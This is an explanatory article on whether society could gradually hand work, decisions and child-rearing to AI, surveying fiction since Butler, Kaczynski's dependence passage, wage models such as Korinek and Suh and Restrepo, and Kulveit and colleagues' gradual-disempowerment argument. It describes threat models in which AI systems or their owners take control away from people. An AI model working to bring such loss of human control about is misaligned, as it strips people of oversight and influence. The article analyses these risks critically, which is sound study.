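# Human dependence on AI labour: could society gradually hand over work, decisions and child-rearing to machines?

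## What is the scenario, and where does the idea come from?

In the long-run scenario of human dependence on AI labour, machines come to do all the work a society needs, people hand them more and more decisions and much of the raising of children, and human society weakens although nobody set out to harm it. AI labour here means work that AI systems or robots do and that an employer would otherwise pay a person to do. Novelists, engineers and AI researchers have described versions of the scenario since the 1860s. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave its name to the economic and political side of the scenario, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover.

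### The chain of claims

Spelled out, the scenario makes five claims:

1. Machines become able to do all necessary work. This condition is full automation: machines can do every task needed for production at least as cheaply as people can.
2. People lose their pay, and with it much of the purpose that a job gave them.
3. Cheap entertainment fills the empty time.
4. People hand over decisions, and much of the upbringing of their children, to machines that seem to do both better.
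5. Skills, births and human influence decline until nobody can undo the change.

Any of these can be true without the next one being true. A country could reach full automation and replace its citizens' wages with income from what the machines produce. People without jobs might spend their time on sport, religion, gardening and each other's company. People who spend their evenings in virtual worlds might still insist on elected officials and raise their own children. Births might fall or recover for reasons unrelated to machines.

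A chain of claims this long is less likely to hold than it seems when someone tells it as a story. If a reader gives each of the five claims a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have come true, the whole chain has a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7^5). But this calculation can also make the outcome seem too unlikely, because some of the claims don't depend on the earlier ones. Managers with secure jobs can leave their decisions to software, and parents may leave a child with a machine tutor because they are busy at work. People could therefore lose influence even in a society with hardly any unemployment.

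People who fear the scenario also imagine different endings. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) notes the same problem with AI "doom" in general, which some people use to mean literal extinction and others use to include the collapse of civilisation. This section distinguishes three end states.

- **Comfortable dependence.** Machines supply what people need. People live well and could still change the arrangement if they wanted to, though they have less and less practice at running anything.
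- **Loss of control.** Machines, or the few people who own them, make the decisions that matter, and the rest of the population has no means of reversing them.
- **Extinction.** No people are left. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, collect events that kill all or almost all humans, but a population can also disappear without any killing if it has too few children for long enough.

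How much control people have is separate from how well they live. Disempowerment is relative when people stay well off but lose their share of influence, and absolute when they can no longer secure even basic needs. Comfortable dependence involves relative disempowerment at most. Loss of control can occur with either kind. A pampered pet, for example, eats every day but has no say over the household. If humanity died out through poverty, it would first be absolutely disempowered, but it could also die out while rich if too few people had children.

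### Butler and the storytellers

In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) trace the idea of machines that reproduce and evolve back to the 1860s, within a decade of Darwin's *Origin of Species*, though they searched mainly in English. They start with Samuel Butler, a young Englishman then living in New Zealand. On 13 June 1863, the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed his letter "Darwin Among the Machines" under the pseudonym Cellarius.

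Butler observed that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that people were giving them more power to regulate themselves every day. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected these successors to be kind, because they would need people to feed them, mend them and build their offspring. They would look after people as people look after horses and dogs, and man would probably be better off "in his state of domestication" than in his wild one. This kindness would last as long as machines could not reproduce without human help, but Butler thought people had every commercial reason to remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on much the same premise, applied to economies and states.

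The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. Butler added that if this is impossible, it proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, and he kept changing his mind. In a second letter, of 1865, he treated machines as extensions of the human body that improve the people who use them. Taylor and Dorin recount that he had turned gloomy again by the time of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the novel, humans and machines evolve together, driven by the market, and the machines live on their makers as parasites. Because machines "so equalise men's powers", natural selection no longer favours the strong, and the human body degenerates. Butler's decline is inherited and takes many generations. Modern versions rely more on deskilling, in which people lose an ability, or never acquire it, because a machine exercises it instead.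 Deskilling can happen within one lifetime, without any genetic change.

E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence on "The Machine Stops" (1909). In the story, people live underground in private rooms where a global Machine satisfies every bodily need. They have time for ideas but have grown physically feeble. The Machine repairs itself with a "mending apparatus", and the society dies when this apparatus falls into disrepair. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which brought the word "robot" into English, the robots by contrast despise their masters and rise against them.

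S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" describes the stage that Butler had left to the future, in which machines design their own offspring and no longer rely on humans to service them. Wright presents their takeover as the inevitable next step of evolution. HiLobrow's *Radium-Age Robots* lists "Automata" as a three-part story in *Weird Tales* for September 1929.

John W. Campbell, later an influential science fiction editor, wrote two versions of the scenario. In "The Last Evolution" (1932), most of mankind is "quite useless" because no productive work is necessary, as quoted in Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity*. Yet Taylor and Dorin read the story as fairly hopeful. In their reading, people and machines live together in peace, human creativity complements machine logic, and humanity dies out only because of an alien invasion. "The Machine" (1935) is darker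 about idleness. A human-like race on a distant planet builds a thinking machine that improves itself and takes care of all their basic needs. They lose their intelligence, their civility and the ability to look after themselves, and begin to worship the machine. It is the machine that decides to reverse the change, leaving the planet because it judges that its presence is harming them and so that they can learn to live independently again.

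Stories are not evidence about what will happen, and machines and people have both multiplied during more than 160 years of these warnings. A sceptic can fairly count that against the idea. The best reply is that machines have needed people to build, supply and repair them throughout that time, so the case Butler worried about, in which they no longer need us, has not yet happened.

### Kaczynski's passage and Joy's essay

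The most widely read modern statement of the idea comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", a mathematician whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. Ray Kurzweil quoted the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which names Kaczynski only on the next page. Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, read it there and reprinted it in his April 2000 *Wired* article, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, and one of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. He still quoted the passage because he saw "some merit in the reasoning" and because it described unintended consequences like those that had followed the overuse of antibiotics and DDT.

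Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people can, and then considers two cases. In one, people let the machines decide for themselves. He thinks people would "drift into a position of such dependence" that they had no practical choice left, rather than deliberately hand over power or have machines seize it. As society grew more complicated, people would delegate one decision after another because the machines' answers gave better results. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running would be too complex for any human to make intelligently. By then nobody could switch the machines off, because "turning them off would amount to suicide".

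In the other case, a tiny human elite keeps control and no longer needs anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else. A humane one might lower the birth rate until the masses die out. A soft-hearted one might look after the masses, meeting their physical needs, raising all children under "psychologically hygienic conditions" and finding each person a wholesome hobby. Kaczynski thought such people might well be happy, but with the status of domestic animals. Butler had earlier used nearly the same image of humans as domestic animals and found it rather agreeable.

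The account of delegation is persuasive because each step looks sensible to the person who takes it. The inference from dependence to control by machines is weaker, and Butler's remark about servitude has the same fault. A city would be ruined if it lost electricity for a year, but the grid does not govern the city. Engineers can alter and replace it piece by piece while it runs. Dependence becomes loss of control only if people have also lost the knowledge to change the system or the authority to order a change. Kaczynski asserts the loss of knowledge without arguing for it. People who could never perform an operation can still often tell whether a surgeon has helped them. Much of the dispute is about how far that kind of judgement would survive in a society run by machines.

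Alongside the passage, Joy presented an argument from the roboticist Hans Moravec that economic competition could drive humans extinct. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, northern mammals with slightly more effective bodies displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that robotic industries would do the same to people in a completely free market. Competing with one another, they would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford the necessities of life, which would mean absolute disempowerment and then death. But Moravec also noted that real markets are not completely free, and that governments could tax the robots' output and keep people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. Extinction in his scenario therefore depends on governments failing to protect people as well as on people losing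 the economic competition.

Joy took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis. Hillis tried to reassure him that the changes in Kurzweil's idea of people merging with robots would come gradually and that people would get used to them. But in Kaczynski's account, people become dependent on machines by getting used to gradual changes.

Dependence was a side issue for Joy, who worried most about technologies that copy themselves, such as engineered organisms and tiny robots. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists had "pounced" on the Kaczynski extract. The extract nevertheless continued to draw responses. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labour*, Samothrakis (2018) took Joy's essay as the most common view of intelligent machines and disputed its first step, arguing from history that machines bring longer hours. By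 his account, peasants had worked about 180 days a year, 11 hours a day, while labourers after the first industrial revolution worked 69 hours a week for nearly the whole year. He expected AI to push hours up again as workers competed against machines for their living.

His figures are mixed, since working hours fell from 1870 until about 1980. He also makes an exception for machines that can replace people entirely and cost no more to reproduce, which comes close to full automation. In 2018 he guessed that such machines were at least 100 years away. He and Joy disagree mostly about how full automation would come about and how long it would take.

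### Turchin and Denkenberger's two routes

In the same year, Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* listed the scenario among several dozen ways AI could end civilisation or the human species. Their version is the closest to the chain of claims above. In it, fairly narrow AI and robots are enough to make the population shrink, the role of humans diminish and human values erode, until people are in the position of an "endangered species" in about 100 years. The scenario does not require superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability.

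Turchin and Denkenberger borrow the mechanism from ecology, where the biggest threat to a species is often competition that shrinks its niche, rather than direct killing. For humans, the niche is paid work. Turchin and Denkenberger see two routes to catastrophe if human labour loses its value. In the first, unemployment destroys people's sense of self-worth. In the second, everyone receives a basic income, a regular payment whether they work or not, but people feel useless and are drawn to addictive products created by AI. These might be games, virtual reality, robot partners or designer drugs, and with brain modification they could approach "wireheading", the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system. Widespread addiction would shorten lives and lower fertility.

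The basic income matters to the argument because it prevents Moravec's ending, in which people starve. It prevents absolute disempowerment, but it also pays for people to withdraw from ordinary life.

The evidence for all this is thin. Turchin and Denkenberger set out to list possible risks and left estimating their likelihood to future work. They do not explain how they arrived at the figure of 100 years. For the self-worth route, they do not explain how unhappy people would become an endangered species. For the addiction route, they cite social media and Japan's *hikikomori*, people who withdraw from social life, and they say that this generation refuses to have families. This illustrates withdrawal but does not show that entertainment caused it or that it would spread to most of a population. In these passages, they also do not mention machines raising children.

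### The autumn of 2026

A broader alarm about AI brought the idea to a mass audience. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published a resignation post, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, sometimes far higher. On 19 October, CBS News' feature *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) covered gradual disempowerment, the slow version of the catastrophe.

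A day later, Landymore (2026) published *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*. Jay Chooi, founder of a company that evaluates robots in the workplace, had told CBS that gradual disempowerment was "on the very top" of his list of worries, and Landymore repeated this. Landymore's own examples were people who let AI plan everything for them, including a hiking trip that left the hikers stranded on a dangerous mountain. These examples are about handing over decisions, and have little to do with the loss of work and nothing to do with births.

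The science writer Philip Ball (2026) objected to the whole debate in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the AI industry itself had imposed. That may be a fair criticism of much of the talk about extinction. It fits the dependence scenario less well, because Butler, Forster and Campbell described it before the AI industry existed.

EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out that Kulveit and colleagues give no probability or timetable for the scenario. It discusses their paper alongside an April 2026 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on more than 20 companies. Where those companies used AI, workers still had paid jobs but spent more of their time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. The MIT researchers found no consistent change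 in the skills the jobs required.

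## What would human work be worth if machines could do all of it?

After full automation, human work would still be worth something, but nobody would normally pay more for it than it cost to have a machine do the same job. If machines are cheap to build and run, that amount can be far less than a person needs to live on. Economists who accept this still disagree about how soon machines will be able to do the last remaining tasks, how cheap they will become, and whether customers will still want people to provide some things.

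### How automation can raise wages and then lower them

Economists who study automation often divide production into tasks. A hospital, for instance, needs people or machines to diagnose, nurse, cook, clean and keep records. If software takes over the records, the hospital can treat more patients only if its staff keep up with the other tasks. Their time becomes the bottleneck, so it is worth more and their wages rise. But the former records clerks also need work. As machines take over more tasks, more people compete for the few that are left, and eventually wages fall.

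Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, put this account into equations. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to perform them, and a threshold that rises over time marks the hardest task machines can do. Below it firms can use machines or people, and above it only people. As long as labour is scarce, output is

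Y = A [K^((σ−1)/σ) Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is the stock of machines and other capital, L the amount of labour, Φ the fraction of tasks that machines can do, and A overall productivity. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set σ below 1, which means that tasks are poor substitutes for each other. For example, extra record-keeping does not make up for missing nurses.

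The formula stops applying once Φ reaches K/(K+L). Beyond that point, so few tasks need a person that some workers have to do jobs machines also do, and one more worker adds as much output as one more machine. Output becomes Y = A(K + L), and the wage equals A, which is also what a worker would earn if machines could do nothing.

One of Korinek and Suh's illustrations has ten units of capital for each worker and tasks that substitute very poorly for one another (σ = 0.2). If the wage is 1 before machines do any work, then by their equations it rises to nearly 7 when machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks and falls back to 1 when they can do 91 per cent. Output grows elevenfold from start to finish, so the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, ends at one-eleventh. Workers in such an economy could see their pay rise for decades and be unable to tell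 from it that the fall was close.

### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

Wages also depend on how much people save and invest. New machines make labour relatively scarce again, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If some tasks always remain for people, either can outpace the other. With the parameter values they chose, wages keep growing as long as the set of human-only tasks shrinks by less than 18 per cent a year. If it shrinks faster, wages end up stuck at A.

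They simulated four cases:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, but never all of them | Rise indefinitely, roughly in step with output growth of 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
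| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then the rest ever more slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Both timelines come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Korinek and Suh used them to illustrate their model, which does not predict when AGI will arrive. The collapse does not depend on the dates or on how much people save. In the basic model, it follows whenever machines can do every task. It comes amid great wealth, since output in the baseline AGI scenario settles into growth of 18 per cent a year.

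Two of the paper's additions have opposite effects on wages. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and give it a tenth of output, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. When they let machines do research, productivity (A) rises rapidly, and wages rise too because they never fall below A. They expect fixed resources to slow this growth eventually, but they do not model the two together.

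A government could protect wages by holding automation back. In one simulation, the country gives up little output at first by doing this, but eventually gives up almost everything it could have produced.

### Restrepo's long run

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks where wages would settle in the long run. He assumes that a finite amount of computing power is enough to do any kind of work, including physical work through machines, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. The first assumption is weaker than full automation, because a machine may be able to do a job but cost too much to be worth using.

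Restrepo then separates bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed. Bottleneck work may include producing energy and food, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Supplementary work may include crafts, hospitality, design and judging. Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because computing power is more useful elsewhere.

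If all work is bottleneck work, long-run output is

Y = A (Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s))

Q is the total stock of computing power, A is now the output that one unit of it produces, and H(s) is the number of people with skill s. CEU(s), their "compute-equivalent units", is the computing power it would take to replicate the most demanding work they do. Before AGI, machines and people can multiply each other's output. In this formula they only add to it. The wage is therefore

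W(s) = A × CEU(s)

A worker earns the value of the computing power that their work saves. This is more than zero, because that computing power has other uses. In supplementary jobs that people still do, wages are below this maximum, because otherwise automating the jobs would save money.

The labour share of income can be no higher than the human share of total computing power, so it shrinks towards zero as computers become more powerful. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and 10^21 for all of today's computers. At the top of that range, eight billion brains together perform roughly 10^28. Computers could one day reach 10^54 by the highest estimate he cites, but the labour share would already be below 1 per cent at 10^30. These figures crudely treat a worker as a brain's worth of calculation, so they show only the scale.

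Yet Restrepo also proves that total wages would be higher than before AGI. Suppose a small cross-section of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI, where they produced things the old way and earned the old wages. In a competitive economy that already uses everyone efficiently, this move cannot raise output, so these workers must produce and earn at least as much outside the zone.

Restrepo's result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's because the two papers measure wages from different starting points. Restrepo compares them with wages in an economy that has no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages never fall below their machine-free level either, but they do fall from a peak that workers reached because machines were already helping them. The simulations begin with machines able to do about 61 per cent of tasks, so wages can fall a long way before they reach the machine-free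 level. People working today could therefore take a large pay cut even if Restrepo's proof holds.

The proof also fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the people in the zone would compete with the AGI economy for land and energy. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, since AGI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that wages and land income combined would still rise. Wages alone could still fall, however, which would leave workers who own no land worse off.

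How disruptive the transition is depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, machines take over gradually and people have time to move to other work. If the limit is knowing how to automate a job, each discovery can suddenly cut pay, while people whose skills can't yet be automated earn large premiums.

### Code and care

People who expect human work to survive often appeal to comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than other producers would, even if it is worse at making everything. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin connect Restrepo's paper with a common version of the argument, in which an AGI might trade with people, as people might with ants, because its own time would have other uses.

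Suppose an AI can produce 100 units of code or 10 units of care in an hour, and a person can produce 1 unit of code or 5 of care. The AI is better at both, but the person has the comparative advantage in care, because the AI gives up 10 units of code for every unit of care and the person gives up only a fifth of a unit.

If the number of machines is fixed and code sells for $1 a unit, a machine that writes 100 units an hour can earn $100 an hour. Providing the five units of care that a person provides in an hour would take the machine half an hour, in which it could have produced $50 of code. A customer would therefore pay a person up to $50 for an hour of care, while an hour of coding would earn that person $1.

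If anyone can add machines for $1 an hour, including hardware, energy and upkeep, firms will add them until an hour of machine time earns no more than it costs. The price of code then falls to 1 cent a unit and the price of care to 10 cents, so the person's hour of care is worth at most $0.50. Care still pays them 50 times as much as code, so their comparative advantage is unchanged. That advantage guarantees them a role, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage.

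After the drop from $50 to $0.50, fifty cents buys 50 units of code, just as $50 did before. If everything else became cheap at the same rate, the carer would be no poorer. But prices may not fall as far for things that machines cannot make more of, such as a room in a city, or things that machines also use, such as electricity. This is the same gap as in Restrepo's proof, and robotic industries could outbid people for these things, as Moravec predicted.

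In general, a person's hourly wage can't exceed the cost of an hour of machine time multiplied by the person's output as a fraction of the machine's. For the carer to earn $15 an hour, an hour of machine time would have to cost at least $30.

### If machines stay expensive

An hour of a care robot's time may well cost more than an hour of a coding program's, because the robot needs a body as well as software. Energy could also keep the price of machine work up. Fortune (2026) lists shortages of grid connections, gas turbines, transformers, water and gallium, of which China refines about 99 per cent. It also cites the International Energy Agency, which expects US data centres to use more electricity by the end of the decade than the production of aluminium, steel, cement and chemicals combined.

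Such shortages protect people's pay while they last, but high prices also give manufacturers a reason to build more turbines and transformers. A permanent energy shortage would help workers in some ways, but it would also raise their heating bills. In Korinek and Suh's model, wage growth under business as usual ends because of a resource that nobody can expand.

Low pay can also prevent automation. Samothrakis pointed to mining and textiles, where labour can be so cheap that automating the work is pointless even when it is possible. He predicted longer working hours because, he argued, workers can compete with machines only on time and adaptability, and most people can no longer fall back on growing their own food.

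Cheap machines could lengthen working hours for a while, because people whose hourly pay falls may work more to cover the rent. But longer hours would not be enough for the carer in the example, who would earn $12 for working 24 hours a day. Long hours are more plausible on the way to full automation than after it, as Samothrakis himself accepted.

### Work that customers want from a person

The wage ceiling assumes that customers do not care who does the work. Korinek and Suh call jobs where people prefer a human "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough such jobs, wages in their model can keep growing even when machines could do everything.

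The economist Alex Imas expects many more exceptions in his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*. He begins with Starbucks, which could have automated more of its coffee-making but concluded that cutting staff had been a mistake and began to hire more baristas per store. Imas predicts that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more of their money in what he calls the relational sector, where the human element is part of what the customer is buying. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists and childcare workers in it, as well as artists.

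Imas's precedent is farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent today. As food became cheap, people spent more on other things, and workers moved into the industries that supplied them. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than 75 per cent of such historical shifts to rising incomes, because people want different things as they get richer.

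He also reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a print by a human artist, but only 21 per cent to that of an AI-generated one. This is good evidence that AI makes a luxury feel less exclusive, but weak evidence about nursing, where patients mostly want to get better. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch", and most parents probably would not.

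In the example above, if customers valued human care three times as much as machine care, the most the carer could earn would rise from $0.50 to $1.50 an hour. They would have to value it 30 times as much for the carer to earn $15. Imas would reply that the premium grows as people get richer, because they compete for what others cannot have. The carer would then depend on customers who still have money, which depends on who receives the income that machines generate.

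Philip Trammell examines the same hope in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) and begins by making the best case for it. Let a person's satisfaction be

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is what machines provide and L is what only people can provide, such as live concerts. Machines can supply up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one. But once someone has a warehouse full of cars and clothes, another warehouse adds almost nothing, and they would rather have a concert ticket. If K grows without limit while L stays fixed, the labour share rises towards 100 per cent.

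Trammell nevertheless expects it to fall towards zero. He writes that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend nearly everything on songs. Mongolians today spend almost nothing on songs, because inventors kept coming up with new things to want, and advanced AI would invent more. People also have limited time, so they might turn down even a free human performance if machine-made entertainment were more absorbing. And human work would have to compete with other scarce things, such as beaches, minerals and historical artefacts.

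The two economists disagree less than it seems. Imas claims only that the labour share will not shrink to zero and that many people will still have relational jobs, not that the share will hold up. In a comment under the essay, Trammell objected that the rich have bought more human services than the poor since the Dark Ages, yet society has become hundreds of times richer and the share it spends on performers is still about zero. Imas answers that care, education and hospitality are a far larger category than performance and together employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. They do employ that many, but people fill many of those jobs today because no machine can do them, and nobody yet knows how many jobs would remain if the only reason to hire people were that customers preferred them.

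### The evidence in late 2026

Software is the best place to look for human bottlenecks, because AI has changed programming more than most work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose by 180 per cent, but the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent and releases of finished software by 30 per cent. Across four app marketplaces, total use of newly launched apps did not rise.

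This is an example of the first half of the task model. People still had to review the code and launch the product, and they could not do it 17 times as fast. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. At that value, there is a limit to how much even unlimited free code would increase releases.

But the bottleneck is easing. Autocomplete alone increased software releases by 10 per cent, a third of the effect of all the tools together, and newer agents can prepare a whole proposed change for a person to approve. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use and measure quality only indirectly.

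The job figures are harder to interpret. In *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report of November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, put the actual number of white-collar jobs at about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the shortfall came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

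AI may explain part of this gap, but the researchers also point to higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom that followed the pandemic. The size of the gap depends on the assumption that office work would otherwise have kept growing at its old pace. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the growth elsewhere shows that employers still wanted human labour in general.

The task models are about pay more than jobs, because they assume that everyone who wants work finds it at the market wage. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, reports something closer to that pattern. Across 321 occupations, real wage growth declined by 6.7 per cent after 2023 in those where people used AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 24.3 per cent for service workers, while top earners saw no significant change.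 This weighs against the idea that service jobs are safe from AI, though two or three years of data cannot show whether the change will last.

Forecasters who expect plenty of work still expect a difficult transition for workers. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, with much of the growth in healthcare, construction and management. They also estimate that about 11 million workers in shrinking occupations may have to change jobs, and that only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining.

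## Would the economy and the state still serve people who no longer earned wages?

A country can become richer while most of its people earn less. If machines did the work, people would live on what they owned and what governments gave them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that either source would be secure. They argue that governments and markets treat people fairly well today partly because states need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. Nobody designed this safeguard, and people would lose it if AI could meet those needs.

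### The six claims of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly just by being necessary, because these systems run on human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
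4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will earn those rewards more efficiently than people do, and cause more of the harm.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a rich industry lobbies for weaker laws.
6. If all the systems drift in the same direction, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and in the end may be unable to keep themselves alive.

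The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which Kulveit and colleagues illustrate with a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply the coffee because they want to earn a living, and customers can pay for it because they have jobs too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. People therefore account for most of both supply and demand in the economy.

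States depend on people too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers became more responsive because they needed their subjects' work, taxes and military service. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd or can stand aside while others overthrow the regime. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove much of that risk for a ruler. Police might also be able to predict and prevent protests.

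People whose work is needed can use that to bargain, and some have won rights that way, but being needed doesn't guarantee influence and isn't the only source of it. Cotton planters in the American South depended entirely on enslaved workers, but kept them working by violence and granted them no rights. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work and have no vote. Most pensioners in rich democracies do no paid work, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote and younger people expect to grow old.

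States support pensioners who no longer earn wages, but those states still depend on other citizens' work. No state has yet had to decide how to treat its people when it needed none of them. Kulveit and colleagues think this is why it is so easy to overlook how much being needed protects people.

### Rich without influence, or poor in a rich economy

In the milder outcome, relative disempowerment, people may live better than they do now. They receive dividends, benefits or a basic income while the economy grows quickly. But AI systems make more and more of the spending and investment decisions, until most economic activity is work such as building computing infrastructure for purposes no human chose. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but whose cultures have little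 influence in the states around them.

Absolute disempowerment could follow if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, as Moravec feared. If a farmer makes $500 a year from a hectare of wheat and a data-centre operator could make $50,000 from it, the landowner will rent to the operator unless people can pay a hundred times as much for the use of the land. Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms to stop maintaining supply chains for human necessities if people account for too little of total spending. They mention virtual worlds and mood-altering drugs as things that could stay cheap, so a person might have unlimited entertainment but struggle to pay for heating.

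This danger would probably come late. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to owners of natural resources at around 5 per cent, with few signs that it is rising. They expect the share to approach 100 per cent only if solar panels and robot factories begin to fill the planet. But their figure leaves out urban land, and rent is already the largest expense for many city households.

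### Who would buy what the machines made?

A common objection is that this could never go so far, because if nobody earned wages, nobody could buy what firms sell, and the owners of the machines would be ruined too.

A single firm can't act on that reasoning, because when it replaces its staff, it saves all their pay but loses only the small part they spent on its products. Production as a whole doesn't need wage earners as customers either. The money from a firm's sales becomes somebody's income, and if it doesn't go to workers, it goes to owners, lenders or the government. They can spend it on yachts, rockets, weapons or more factories, so business would shift from supermarkets to shipyards, for example. If owners tried to save more than firms wanted to invest, there could be a deep slump, especially if wages fell quickly. That would put pressure on governments to give people money, but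 it wouldn't force them to.

The blogger Scott Alexander took this idea to its limit in *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 Slate Star Codex post that drew on the philosopher Nick Land. He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the human race, the workers support families, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice.

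The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, and each replacement raises its profits. An automated investment fund buys the shares. The batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If every company changed in this way, the economy could keep building mines, roads and factories, and might even spread to other planets, without serving anybody. In Alexander's simplest example, a company that makes mining robots and a company that makes steel could expand together for ever by trading robots for steel.

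Alexander doubted his own story. He reasoned that the first companies had to sell to people and later ones to those companies, so every chain of sales should lead back to a human buyer. Nobody would have a reason to finance a closed loop of companies. People also financed the first companies, so they should be the ultimate shareholders, though he was not sure of this. He thought people might still drop out of the chain by accident. If a hundred layers of companies separated a mine from the final customer, and each slightly misjudged what the next needed, the mine might end up doing something of no use to anyone. His real-life example was a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that financial traders could exploit the delay in signals. He wrote, "I don't think the future will be like this", because he expected superintelligence to arrive before an economy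 could form around it.

The first commenter on the essay objected that nobody could automate the consumer, because even if AI made almost everyone obsolete, a few million very rich people would still own the machines and want things from them. Other critics compare the ascended economy to a financial bubble. They argue that when part of an economy produces only for itself, investors eventually find that it has no final customer, and their investments collapse in value.

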